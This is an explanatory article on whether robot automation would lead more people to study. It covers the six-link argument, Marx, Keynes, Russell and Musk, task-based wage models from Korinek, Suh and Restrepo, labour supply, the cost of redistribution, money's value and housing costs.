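# Post-scarcity economics: if robots did most manual work, would more people study?

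## The argument that automation would free people to study

Post-scarcity is a hypothetical condition in which the goods people need are so abundant that they are free, or nearly free, to everyone. Writers have imagined it since at least the nineteenth century, usually as a result of machines, and have disagreed about how people would then spend their time. In one hopeful account, robots would take over blue-collar and semi-skilled work, meaning manual and routine jobs such as assembly, driving, cleaning and warehouse work that take months rather than years to learn. Goods would become so cheap that money mattered little, and large numbers of people would turn to education and research.

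### Six links

That answer is a chain of six claims:

1. Machines can do the work.
2. Goods become cheap as a result.
3. People who no longer earn wages still get a share of the goods.
4. They have free time.
5. They use the time to study.
6. The study is worth having, either for them or for what humanity knows.

The conclusion needs all six, and each can fail even when everything before it holds.

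Robots may be too clumsy for most manual jobs, or more expensive than the people who do them now. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Elon Musk* described humanoid robots as nowhere near ready for real-world use. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fortune (2026) that robots remain expensive and highly specialised. She expects slow progress, because engineers have been improving machines for two centuries and each gain in an old technology tends to cost more than the last.

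Even if robots did most manual work, goods might still not be cheap, because labour is only one of the things that go into them. Economists call a thing scarce when it has a price above zero, so that using it in one way means giving up another use. Farmland beside a city is scarce because building houses on it means giving up the wheat it could grow. The land would still have a price even if robots could build the houses for almost nothing.

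People with no income cannot buy even cheap goods, and automation can reduce the labour share, the part of an economy's income that goes to people for their work rather than to the owners of capital and land. If a bakery has £1,000 a day left after buying flour and fuel, and pays its bakers £600 of it, its labour share is 60 per cent. If an automatic oven then lets the owner cut the wage bill to £200, the share drops to 20 per cent, though the bakery makes as many loaves as before. One remedy is a basic income, a regular payment to every person with no condition of work or need, such as £800 a month to both a surgeon and an unemployed driver. Automation does not bring this about by itself. Governments have to choose it, and Samuel Solomon, a labour economist at Temple University, told Fortune that finding the political will is a separate problem from establishing the need.

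People with a secure income may also keep working to get positional goods, which are things they value because others lack them. A place at the top-ranked university is a positional good, since robots could build more lecture halls but only one university can rank first. Competition for such goods has no natural end, however much the economy produces, so a parent may keep working forty hours a week to pay for tutors that the neighbours cannot afford.

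Whether free time turns into study depends partly on opportunity cost, which is what a person gives up by choosing one thing over another. For students, this is mainly lost wages. A nineteen-year-old who could earn £22,000 a year in a warehouse gives up £66,000 by taking a three-year degree, even if the teaching is free. If robots take the warehouse job, that cost disappears. This is the best economic reason to expect more students, but losing the job also cuts the cost of spending three years on screen entertainment by the same £66,000.

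Finally, the extra study may not be worth much. A degree is partly a positional good. If employers use it to pick out the top tenth of applicants, doubling the number of graduates does not make that tenth any larger. New researchers may find only what machines would have found sooner. Study can still be good for the person who does it, but that is a claim about how to live that wage data cannot settle.

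### Marx, Keynes and Russell

Karl Marx sketched the argument in 1858, in a passage of the *Grundrisse* now known as *The Fragment on Machines*. He looked forward to cutting society's necessary labour to a minimum, which would give everyone time for "artistic, scientific etc. development". He expected this development to free still more time, because it would also make people more productive. But he thought capitalism would prevent this. The owners of machines live on the labour that workers do beyond their own needs, so they turn the time that machines save into more work for profit. In his view, spare time would grow for all only when the workers controlled that surplus labour themselves. Of the six links, Marx had little doubt about the machines and great doubt about the share and the free time.

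John Maynard Keynes, the British economist, was less concerned about ownership. His essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) began as a 1928 talk at a boys' school in Hampshire, according to The Japan Times (2024), and was published as the Depression set in. He predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, provided there were no important wars and no important growth in population. That requires compound growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. Keynes also expected a problem he named "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, but he called it a "temporary phase of maladjustment".

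Keynes based his case for an end to economic striving on a distinction between absolute and relative needs. We feel absolute needs whatever our neighbours have, and he thought people could satisfy them, perhaps quite soon. We feel relative needs only because meeting them lifts us above others. He conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, a problem later discussed in terms of positional goods, but he largely left them aside.

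The famous forecast of a fifteen-hour week is odder than its reputation. Project Syndicate's *Labor’s Paradise Lost* (2012) summarised it as the amount of work people would have to do to produce what they needed. Keynes actually brought in the fifteen hours as a kind of medicine. He thought people would be so unused to idleness that everybody would need some work to be content, and he proposed to spread the remaining jobs thinly, in three-hour shifts, to "put off the problem for a great while". The problem was leisure. (Hours did fall after 1930, though by Project Syndicate's account they stopped falling in the 1980s.)

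Keynes was gloomy about how people would use their leisure. He wrote that no country could look forward to the age of leisure "without a dread", and he feared a general nervous breakdown. He based this on people who already had money and no duties, namely the bored wives of the well-to-do and the rich of his day, most of whom he thought had "failed disastrously" at filling their time. This is casual observation of a small and unusual class, and Keynes himself felt sure that everyone else would do better with practice. He said little about study. He hoped people would cultivate "the art of life itself", but he never predicted that they would fill the universities.

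The philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similar prediction in *In Praise of Idleness* (1932), where he proposed a four-hour working day. In his best-known example, a certain number of men make all the pins the world needs in eight hours a day, until an invention lets them make twice as many. Pins are already so cheap that a lower price would hardly increase sales. In a sensible world, Russell wrote, everyone would go home after four hours. In the actual world, the men still work eight hours, some employers go bankrupt, and half the men lose their jobs. The total amount of leisure is the same in both cases, but in the second it takes the form of unemployment.

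The example isolates the effect of how spare hours are shared, because the machines, the cheap pins and the number of spare hours are the same in both cases. It assumes that cheaper pins would not sell in much greater numbers and that the dismissed men would not find other work. Otherwise, the invention would produce more goods instead of more leisure. As evidence that a rich economy could sustain short hours, Russell cited the First World War. Millions left ordinary production for the army and the munitions factories, yet he claimed, without giving figures, that unskilled workers on the Allied side lived better than before or since.

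With four-hour days, Russell expected that everyone with scientific curiosity would be able to indulge it, and that doctors and teachers would have time to keep up with their subjects. But he guessed only that "at least one per cent" of people would give their spare time to pursuits of public importance. He also recalled that the old leisure class had produced one Darwin and tens of thousands of country gentlemen who never thought about anything more intelligent than fox-hunting and punishing poachers. He thought schooling could improve on that ratio, but while the popular argument expects leisure to lead to education, his required education to come before the leisure, or at least alongside it. He accepted that a man who has worked long hours all his life will be bored if he is suddenly idle, so he made it essential to the scheme that education go further than it did and give people tastes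 that would let them use leisure well.

### Elon Musk's version

The best-known advocate of the idea today is Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. In November 2025, Fortune reported, he said that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years. He compared having a job to growing vegetables in the back garden, which some people like to do even though buying them is easier. *5 Wild Tech Predictions Elon Musk Says Will Reshape The World* (International Business Times, September 2026) again listed optional work among his forecasts, along with more than a billion robots.

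Musk explained his reasoning to Larry Fink of the investment firm BlackRock at Davos in January 2026, in a conversation that the World Economic Forum has transcribed. He said economic output is the average productivity of a robot multiplied by the number of robots. He expects more robots than people, and so many goods that nobody will be able to think of anything else to ask for. The arithmetic is fine, but it covers only the first two links of the argument, and only if the robots are as capable as he expects and nothing else, such as land or electricity, runs short. Musk told Fink that electrical power was the limiting factor for AI.

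Fink asked more than once whether the gains would be broad or narrow. Musk answered that they would naturally be broad, because AI companies will seek as many customers as they can and the cost of AI is plummeting. That is a reason to expect wide access among people who can pay, but it does not explain where people without wages would get the money. Musk's answer is "universal high income", a phrase he used in 2024 without saying how the system would work. *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future* (Fore, 2026) reports an interview in which he used the phrase again and doubted that money would matter at all.

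In the same interview, Musk advised the young to get as broad an education as possible, across the arts, sciences and engineering. His reason was that people must be able to formulate the question "in order to know what to ask the robots for". He was recommending study as training for instructing machines, though people sometimes quote him as though he expected a great turn to learning. The advice is hard to reconcile with his other forecasts, that robots will teach and that people will run out of requests. Fore pointed out that careful prompting already matters less than it did, because AI has become better at understanding ordinary language. The advice makes most sense for a transition period in which machines are able but still need detailed direction.

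Musk also stands to make a great deal of money if investors believe his forecast that everyone will soon own a robot. Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, and he wants it to account for 80 per cent of the company's value. His pay package, worth up to $1 trillion, includes a goal of delivering one million humanoid robots, and at Davos he said he expected to be selling them to the public by the end of 2027. His forecast may still be right, but this financial interest makes his confidence weak evidence for it, particularly as Optimus has had production delays and, as Fore noted, Musk has repeatedly pushed back his dates.

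### Manual work only, or mental work as well

Marx, Keynes and Russell were mostly thinking of machines that relieve people of physical and routine labour. Many people who repeat the argument today still imagine this manual-only version, in which robots work in warehouses while people study. In the full version, machines also do mental work, including the work of graduates and researchers.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, models full automation in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). He starts with the usual model of an industrial economy, in which output is Y = A·F(K, L), where K is capital such as buildings and equipment, L is human labour, A is the state of technology and F is a rule for combining the inputs. Labour is the scarce input because firms can build more equipment much faster than the population grows. Korinek then supposes that AI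 can do any cognitive task a person can, and that robots able to do any physical task soon follow. The formula becomes Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M is machines. He adds M to L because he assumes a machine can replace a worker anywhere, and he also assumes firms can always build more machines. He lists the loss in value of human capital, meaning people's skills and education, among the main challenges that would follow.

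Whether robots do only manual work or all work matters more to the later steps of the argument than to the early ones. If they do only manual work, mental work is still scarce and graduates can still sell it. With warehouse jobs gone, the college wage premium (how much more graduates earn than people without a degree) would probably be large. But then people would be studying because money still matters a great deal. If robots do all work, goods could be far cheaper because production would no longer be limited by human effort, but the wage reason for studying would disappear. The scientific reason might disappear too, if machines do the research better. The case for study would then rest on the view of Marx and Russell that it is part of a good life. People who expect both abundance and a rush to the universities tend to take the cheap goods from full automation and the motive to study from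 manual-only automation.

Automation has also arrived in an order that neither version describes. Software that does mental work has advanced quickly, while general-purpose robots have lagged. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект і робототехніка* (2026) reported that Musk, at a G20 technology summit in September 2026, said that within 12 to 18 months AI would do almost any task that does not involve physically moving matter. He said physical work would take longer to automate because it needs complex supply chains. He estimated that AI would raise world output by 20 to 30 per cent, and that a billion humanoid robots would raise it tenfold. If he is right, AI will compete with graduates for work before robots produce most of the abundance. For some years a warehouse job might be safer than the job a degree leads to, and a young person choosing between them would have less reason to study than before.

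## What economic models predict for wages, hours and unemployment

Economists once modelled labour as a single quantity, so they could not explain why a new machine helped some workers and harmed others. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), they next divided workers into more and less educated groups, and later modelled tasks instead, because the same technology may replace people in one firm and help them in another. In a task model, making any product takes many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do some. Wages depend on how many tasks still need a person and how much machinery there is for the rest.

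### Why wages can rise and then fall

In a hypothetical town, making a bicycle takes ten tasks, each a day's work for one person. A hundred workers make ten bicycles a day, so each earns a tenth of a bicycle. The town then gets 135 robots, which work as fast as people but can do only five of the tasks. The workers move to the other five, 20 to a task, and the town makes 20 bicycles a day. There are enough robots for 27 a day, so the number of workers now limits output. With robots to spare, their owners compete rents down towards nothing, and a worker's daily pay doubles to a fifth of a bicycle.

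Suppose engineers now teach the robots four more tasks, so that only the final inspection needs a person. Spread over the other nine tasks, the 135 robots come to 15 per task, enough to keep only 15 inspectors busy. Most of the other 85 workers have to take jobs beside the robots. Together, the 235 workers and robots make 23.5 bicycles a day, the town's highest output yet. But most workers now do tasks that robots can also do, and no employer will pay them more than a robot costs. Pay falls back to a tenth of a bicycle, where it stood before the first robot arrived.

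Economists call the crowding of workers into the remaining tasks the displacement effect. The productivity effect works in the opposite direction: machines make the whole product cheaper, so people buy more of it and of everything else, which raises demand for the remaining human tasks. The productivity effect is stronger while machines do few tasks, and the displacement effect is stronger when few tasks are left for people. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, prove that wages rise and then fall in this way whenever the stock of machinery is fixed and one task is a poor substitute for another. In one of their examples, with ten units of capital for every unit of labour, wages climb to nearly seven times their starting level, then drop by about 85 per cent as machines go from doing 83 per cent of tasks to doing 91 per cent. Past wage growth alongside automation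 is therefore weak evidence about what will happen to wages when few tasks are left for people.

The number of robots can also grow. If the town saved until it had 1,000 robots, and inspection still needed a person, there would be 111 robots on each of the other nine tasks. The hundred inspectors would again limit output, this time to 100 bicycles a day, and each would earn a whole bicycle. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation, which workers win if investment outpaces the loss of tasks. Workers cannot win once robots can also inspect, because an extra worker then adds only a tenth of a bicycle, however many robots there are.

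How much pay suffers before that point depends on how readily firms replace people with machines, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 3 means that if wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of machine work, firms use 3 per cent more machine work for each hour of human work. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives two thresholds. More AI lowers labour's share of income above an elasticity of 1, but lowers wages only above about 3. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) derives the same wage threshold, which is one divided by capital's share of income. Between the two thresholds, workers' share of income falls each year but their pay still rises, so nothing pushes them out of work.

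### Manual tasks, mental tasks, or both

The college wage premium depends on which workers machines replace. In *Artificial intelligence and the skill premium*, Bloom, Prettner and colleagues (2023) model an economy in which robots replace workers without degrees and AI replaces graduates. If only robots advance, displaced drivers and packers crowd into the remaining jobs open to people without degrees. Graduates face no new competition, and cheap robot work makes their own work more valuable. The premium rises, which gives young people a good financial reason to study.

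That reason may not last, even if robots never learn to do mental work. *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2026) finds that technologies need more skilled workers when they are new than when they are older. In its model, a burst of invention from the 1970s raises the college premium by 32 per cent, and the premium begins to fall in the 2010s, after invention has slowed. The American record is similar. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium?*, workers with a degree earned about 39 per cent more than those with only a high school education in 1980 and 79 per cent more in 2000, and then the gap stopped growing for twenty years.

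If only AI advances, the effect reverses and graduates' wage advantage shrinks. In the model by Bloom and colleagues, graduates start out earning twice as much as other workers. The ratio falls to 1.70 when the stock of AI is worth half as much as the stock of robots, to 1.62 when they are worth the same, and to 1.52 when AI is worth twice as much. This result depends on AI replacing graduates more easily than non-graduates can replace them. Bloom and colleagues warn that the size of the fall depends on elasticities that nobody has estimated well, and that a growing number of robots would offset part of it.

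Manual workers could do very well from automation. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), AI does all the mental work, but at least one essential physical task always needs humans. Labour's share of income then stays fixed at the weight of physical work in production. If that weight is 30 per cent, labour always receives 30 per cent of income, so wages grow in line with output. This is close to the opposite of the popular argument, because it would make everyone richer while removing the wage incentive to get a degree.

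Pay data from the United States loosely fit the mental-only case, with graduate pay under pressure so far but far from collapsing. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper in which José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín put the premium at 0.626 in 2022 and 0.575 in 2026, a drop of about 8 per cent on their measure. They link 28 per cent of the drop to AI exposure but say the link is not causal. Tyler Cowen, the economist who posted the abstract, doubts that AI is behind the change. In a separate paper, *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (2026), Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín found wages 4.9 per cent lower in jobs highly exposed to AI than in jobs with little exposure, and no detectable difference in employment.

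In the model of *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the pay gap between workers whose skills complement AI and workers whom AI can replace widens as AI improves. Replaceable workers earn only what it would cost to have AI produce the same output. This divide may not match the one between people with and without degrees. A degree would raise someone's pay if it moved them into the complementary group, but the boundary between the groups keeps shifting.

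Korinek and Suh model the case in which machines take over both manual and mental work. They rank workers by the hardest task each can do. Once machines pass a worker's level, that worker earns the machine rate, and people with more training lose more because their wages were higher. For a time, a shrinking group of the most able workers earns ever higher wages, so a few degrees might be worth a lot while most are worth nothing. If machines pass everyone, that wage premium disappears too.

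### When machines can do all the work

Korinek models the industrial economy as Y = A·F(K, L) and full automation as Y = A·F(K, L + M). For most of history, he argues, the formula was Y = A·F(T, L), where T is land. Land was scarce, population grew until an extra worker produced only enough to survive on, and one person more or less made little difference to the economy. Labour became the bottleneck with industry, and output in rich countries has since grown about twentyfold, with wages rising in parallel. He thinks wages are high because labour is scarce, and that machines could end that scarcity.

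Wages fall in the last formula because it adds L and M together. In a competitive market a worker earns what one more worker adds to output, which is now the same as what one more machine adds. Suppose output is K to the power 0.3 times (L + M) to the power 0.7, and there are 100 workers and no machines that can replace them. Workers get 70 per cent of income. If 900 such machines are added and K, the buildings and ordinary equipment, stays the same, output rises fivefold, the wage halves, and the workers' share falls to 7 per cent. If K also grows tenfold, the wage returns to its old level and output is ten times as high, but the workers' share is still 7 per cent. For the wage to rise above its old level, K would have to grow by a larger factor than L + M, or A, the state of technology, would have to improve.

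Korinek and Suh simulate the move towards full automation in four scenarios. Two end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to perform every task people can.

| Scenario | How fast machines take tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | They rise roughly in step with output |
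| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share quickly, then a long tail that machines take slowly | They collapse early and recover from about year 9 |

In Korinek and Suh's model, output grows by about 2 per cent a year under business as usual. Once the AGI scenarios settle down, it grows by 18 per cent a year, fast enough to double in a little over four years. With the starting values they chose, the wage in these scenarios falls to a little over a third of its initial level and stays there while output keeps growing.

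These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are poor forecasts. The 20 years and the 5 years come from a 2023 guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and the 18 per cent follows almost directly from assuming that each unit of capital produces half its own value every year. The order of events matters more than the dates. In both AGI scenarios, wages collapse before machines can do everything, while some people still have work that machines cannot do.

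The bout of automation looks most like the present, since Korinek and Suh's example is AI that quickly automates mental jobs and leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages fall because there is too little machinery for the number of tasks it can do, as in the bicycle town with 135 robots. Owners keep investing until the machinery catches up, people become scarce again and wages recover. Students give up little pay by not working during the low years, and the recovery may later reward what they learned. This makes it the most favourable of the four scenarios for studying, but only for people who can cover their living costs in the meantime.

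Small changes to the assumptions greatly change the results. If a tenth of income goes to something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25. If machines also automate research, A rises quickly and wages recover after a collapse. To protect wages, governments could reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, or slow automation. Korinek and Suh calculate a pace of automation that keeps wages growing indefinitely. It gives up little output at first, but eventually almost all of what full automation would have produced.

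### Would there always be work for people?

Some economists reply that, because of comparative advantage, people will always have something worth doing even if machines are better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can complete 100 tax returns or give 20 haircuts, while a person can complete one tax return or give one haircut. The machine gives up five tax returns for each haircut, while the person gives up only one. Machine time is therefore better spent on tax returns, which leaves the person a job as a barber.

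The arithmetic is correct, and it guarantees work of some kind, but Korinek replies that it doesn't show what happens to pay over time. The barber's real pay depends on the terms of trade, meaning how much of other people's or machines' output an hour of cutting hair will buy. Once there are enough machines to cut some hair as well, a haircut cannot cost more than the three minutes of machine time it saves. If machine time rents for £100 an hour, the barber earns £5 an hour. If the rent falls to £1, the barber earns 5p. Korinek compares workers to horses, which still have a comparative advantage over people in some work, though the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value.

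But prices fall too. When machine time costs £1 an hour, a haircut costs 5p and a tax return 1p, so an hour of barbering still buys one haircut or five tax returns, at least as much as the barber could produce alone in that time. The barber loses out on things that machines cannot make more of. If the rent on the barber's flat does not fall along with the price of haircuts, a wage of 5p an hour will not cover it. The dispute over comparative advantage is largely about how much of what people need depends on land, energy and other things in limited supply.

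*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computing power ("compute") can eventually do any work and its supply grows without limit. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth requires, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which can stay the same size while the economy expands. In the model, machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may stay human. People still earn wages because each hour they work saves some compute, but no wage can exceed the cost of the compute needed to do the same work.

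Labour's share of income then shrinks towards zero, because compute keeps growing while the number of people does not. Total wages are still at least as high as before AGI. In the proof, a hypothetical group of workers moves into a zone without AI and produces as people did in the past. They could earn the old wage there, so the outside economy must pay at least as much.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because Restrepo's baseline is an economy with no compute at all. Workers in 2026 already earn more than they would in that economy because machines help them, and the theorem does not guarantee that they will keep the difference. When the wage collapses in Korinek and Suh's model, it also falls to what it would be without any automation. Restrepo's guarantee covers the total, not each person, and holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. He acknowledges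 that the proof fails if the zone without AI has to compete with a highly automated economy for land and fuel. He thinks the possible damage is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

His account of wages also affects what would be worth learning, because pay depends on the compute needed to replace a person, and some of the hardest tasks for machines are easy for people. Korinek and Suh point out that a computer can add two numbers in a single operation, while walking on two legs over rough ground takes a great many. If wages worked this way, three years of studying accountancy could add less to someone's pay than the ability to climb a ladder.

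### Fewer hours or no job

People do not choose to work less in any of these models. Korinek and Suh assume that each household has a fixed amount of labour and sells all of it, so a fall in demand for labour shows up entirely as lower pay. The popular argument requires people to work shorter hours and be content with that, which needs a separate theory.

In the standard model, a higher wage affects working hours in two opposing ways. Each hour off means giving up more pay, which encourages work (the substitution effect). But people are also richer, and richer people want more free time as well as more goods (the income effect). Theory alone therefore doesn't determine whether a rising wage shortens the working week. A falling wage reverses both effects. Workers give up less pay by taking an hour off, but they are poorer and may need to work every hour they can. Money people receive whether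 or not they work, such as a basic income, has only an income effect, so it reduces hours.

An example shows how much depends on that kind of money. A warehouse worker has 100 waking hours a week and £150 of bills that she must pay. After those, she puts a weight of 0.4 on spending and 0.6 on free time. The usual formula has her work 40 − 0.6 × (N − 150) ÷ w hours, where w is her hourly wage and N is her weekly income from other sources. (The weights are illustrative.)

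- At £15 an hour and no other income, she works 46 hours and earns £690.
- If robots push the wage down to £5, she wants to work 58 hours, for £290.
- If the wage is £5 and she also receives £300 a week, she works 22 hours and has £410.
- If the wage is £5 and she receives £500 a week, she stops working.

The same fall in wages makes her work 12 more hours a week if none of the lost pay is replaced, and leads her to stop working if enough of it is. She gains the free time that Keynes and Russell hoped for only in the last two cases, and she might use it to study. In the second case, she has less time for a course than she had before the robots came.

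The warehouse worker may also find no work at all. In these models, wages fall until every willing worker has a job. Real labour markets have minimum wages and union agreements, and some workers cannot live on what a machine costs to run. A collapse in the value of labour would therefore appear partly as unemployment. The warehouse worker would want 58 hours and have none, and that lost work is leisure only if she still has an income. Restrepo expects sudden job losses if the pace of change depends on better algorithms, because firms then adopt each new system as soon as it works. If the pace depends on the supply of compute, workers have time to move to other work.

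Edhan and Hellman explain why some people may bear the whole loss and others almost none. They treat a job as a bundle of core tasks and assume that a person keeps it as long as there is at least one core task that machines cannot do. When machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, chosen at random, 10 per cent of jobs with one core task survive, compared with 41 per cent of jobs with five and 65 per cent of jobs with ten. At 99 per cent, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 per cent. Near full automation, total pay can shrink almost to nothing because so few jobs remain, while average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises. Similarly, half of Russell's pin-makers lost their jobs while the other half stayed on full hours. The model probably overstates how many jobs survive, since an employer can combine the leftover tasks from several jobs into one.

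### The cost of replacing lost wages

Suppose an economy produces 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital and land. Automation doubles output to 200 and cuts the labour share to 20 per cent. Workers now earn 40, a third less than before, and owners receive 160. A transfer of 20 from owners, or 10 per cent of output, brings workers back to 60 and leaves owners with 140, three and a half times what they started with. This illustrates Korinek's claim that a "small sliver" of the gains could leave nobody worse off.

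How small the sliver is depends on how much output grows. With a labour share of 20 per cent throughout, the sums are:

| Output | Wages | Transfer needed to reach 60 | As a share of output | Left for owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 40 | 40% | 40 |
| 150 | 30 | 30 | 20% | 90 |
| 200 | 40 | 20 | 10% | 140 |
| 300 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 240 |

If automation changes who gets the income without adding to it, the owners gain nothing after paying for the transfer and will presumably fight it. Edhan and Hellman show that automation can shift income in this way. Investment normally depends partly on workers' savings, so a fall in wages would slow automation. But an economy can reach "automation breakaway", the point at which machine owners' savings alone can pay for further automation. It can reach that point and stay beyond it while the latest round of automation is lowering output, because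 that round moves income to people who reinvest it, so automation can pay for itself without producing abundance.

Even with output at 200, the transfer only restores workers' old income, which would now be 30 per cent of output instead of 60. Keeping their share at 60 per cent would take a transfer of 80. A basic income also costs more than the table suggests because it goes to everyone. If owners are a fifth of the population, giving workers 20 means paying out 25, though the owners get 5 of that back.

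Governments would have to raise the money from something other than wages. If a state taxes wages at 30 per cent, its revenue in this example falls from 18 to 12 just as more people need help. Korinek suggests taxing capital, including AI systems, or introducing a new kind of value-added tax that would reach what AI produces. A tax of 12.5 per cent on the owners' 160 would raise the 20, but taxing capital discourages the investment that lets workers win the race against automation. A value-added tax is harder on people who live on the transfer, since they pay part of the tax when they shop. Restrepo proposes treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. In the example, a public fund that owned an eighth of all capital and land would collect the same 20 without a new tax, but the state would first have to buy or take that share.

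Any of these needs a legislative majority, and either the consent or the defeat of the people who own the machines. After breakaway the owners no longer need workers' savings, so they have one less reason to compromise. In the aggressive scenario wages collapse in about the third year, before years of rapid growth have made the sliver small, so transfers would have to be largest relative to output at the start. Existing programs would not help much, because pensions, unemployment benefits and, in many countries, health care depend on having had a job.

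Agreement on redistribution would be hardest to reach between countries. A national government can tax some citizens to support others. Korinek notes that no established institutions do this between countries on a large scale, though many poorer economies rely on the labour-intensive industries that automation threatens. If robots in Germany replace garment workers in Bangladesh, the extra output and the robots' owners are in Germany, where the Bangladeshi government cannot tax them.

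## When money would lose its value

A basic income, a tax on machines and a public share in capital are all ways of getting money to people who have lost their wages. Nobody would need them if money stopped mattering, as Musk expects. But people who say that money will lose its value can mean three things: that it will buy less, that having more of it will add little to anyone's life, or that nobody will use it because everything they want is free.

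Inflation reduces what money can buy when spending grows faster than the supply of things to buy. In Germany in the autumn of 1923, prices doubled every few days. Germans still wanted money, but they hurried to spend their marks the same day and tried to get dollars. Inflation like this means that goods are scarce compared with the money people are trying to spend, so it does not bring an economy closer to post-scarcity.

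Satiation is the point at which more money adds nothing to a person's life. Economists more often assume something weaker, that each extra pound adds less than the one before. One common formula measures the benefit of an income by its logarithm, so going from £20,000 to £40,000 a year helps as much as going from £200,000 to £400,000. An extra pound is then worth a tenth as much to someone on £200,000 as to someone on £20,000, but it is always worth something. Everyone would reach satiation only if their wants stopped growing at some income and the economy provided that income to all. Businesses would then still use money to buy supplies, but few people would take a job for the pay.

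Money would fall out of use altogether only under much stricter conditions. Everything people want would have to cost almost nothing to make, including the energy, materials and land that go into it. Goods that are merely free to the user still depend on money. A public library, for example, lends books free, but the council pays for the heating and the librarian out of taxes. There could also be no positional goods, which people want for their rarity, because making more of them would not meet the demand. People would have to trust that goods would still be free in their old age and that robots would rebuild a house that burned down, or they would want to save money. The state could not demand taxes in money either, because people would then need money to pay them.

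People could study instead of working even in a world that still used money, if they had a secure income and felt that earning more was not worth the hours.

### Musk's forecast and the quantity of money

"Money won't matter in 2036," Elon Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, in July 2026. He said that people want money for food, housing, transport and entertainment, and that AI and robots will provide more of these than anyone could consume (The Economist, *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, 2026). He accepted that people would need money until then, and that a world war or a pandemic could upset the forecast. The investor Vinod Khosla responded that money would cease to matter "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, 2026).

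Beddoes asked what people without jobs would live on. Musk said the Treasury should send them cheques. She objected that this would cause inflation, and he replied that output would grow faster than the money supply, so prices would fall. The year before, Fortune (2025) had quoted him making the same argument, that governments would be unable to increase the money supply as fast as output.

Economists relate money to prices with the equation MV = PY. M is the amount of money, V is the number of times a year the average pound is spent on newly made goods and services, P is the average price and Y is the quantity produced in a year. Suppose a town has £1 million in money and makes only loaves of bread, a million a year. If the average pound is spent on them twice a year, total spending is £2 million a year, so a loaf costs £2.

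If the money supply grows by 10 per cent and output by 30 per cent while V stays the same, the new price level is 1.10 ÷ 1.30, or about 0.85 of the old one. Prices fall by about 15 per cent, and the loaf costs £1.69. Musk's arithmetic is right, but each pound now buys 18 per cent more bread, so money has become more valuable. If the same thing happened every year for ten years, output would be nearly fourteen times as high and a loaf would still cost 38p. The equation gives a price above zero at any finite output, so deflation cannot be the reason that money stops mattering.

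Musk's version leaves out V. People who believed money would be useless in 2036 would have good reason to spend it sooner. If this faster spending raised V by half in one year, prices would rise by 27 per cent despite the extra bread.

His two claims about M are also in tension. If the Treasury can create money in a database at will, as he said, nothing forces the money supply to lag behind output, and deflation would be a policy choice. New money could fund some of the cheques, but only while growth lasts. In the town, when output rises by 30 per cent, the Treasury can issue £300,000 without raising prices, which is 11.5 per cent of the year's output. When growth drops to 2 per cent, it can issue £20,000, or about 1 per cent. A lifelong income would therefore also need funding from taxes or a share of ownership. Musk told Beddoes that he expected to pay many trillions in tax, but also that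 taxation would become "somewhat irrelevant".

Falling prices would hurt anyone who had borrowed to study. If prices fell 15 per cent a year for three years, a graduate's £30,000 debt would be worth as much as about £48,900 at the start. If wages had fallen too, the debt would take far longer to repay.

### Cheap goods and expensive land

Korinek objects to the idea that all prices will collapse. He argues that relative prices determine who gets what. Even if every price falls in pounds, a flat becomes more expensive relative to a shirt if the shirt's price falls by a larger percentage. He thinks computers, robots and human labour might become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food.

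Suppose a household spends 60 on manufactured goods and 40 on rent. Suppose robots then cut the cost of the goods by 90%, and rent rises by 50%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods | 60 | 6 |
| Housing | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 66 |
| Housing as a share of spending | 40% | 91% |

The household's basket costs 34 per cent less, so a statistician using the old basket would report deflation. With an income of 100, the household is much better off. If its wages collapse and its income falls to 50, it can buy the manufactured goods eight times over but cannot pay the rent. Neighbours with the same income who own their homes outright live in near abundance. If every tenant has an income of 100 and nobody builds more homes, tenants may bid against each other with the 34 they have saved, which could push rent as high as 94 without housing anyone better.

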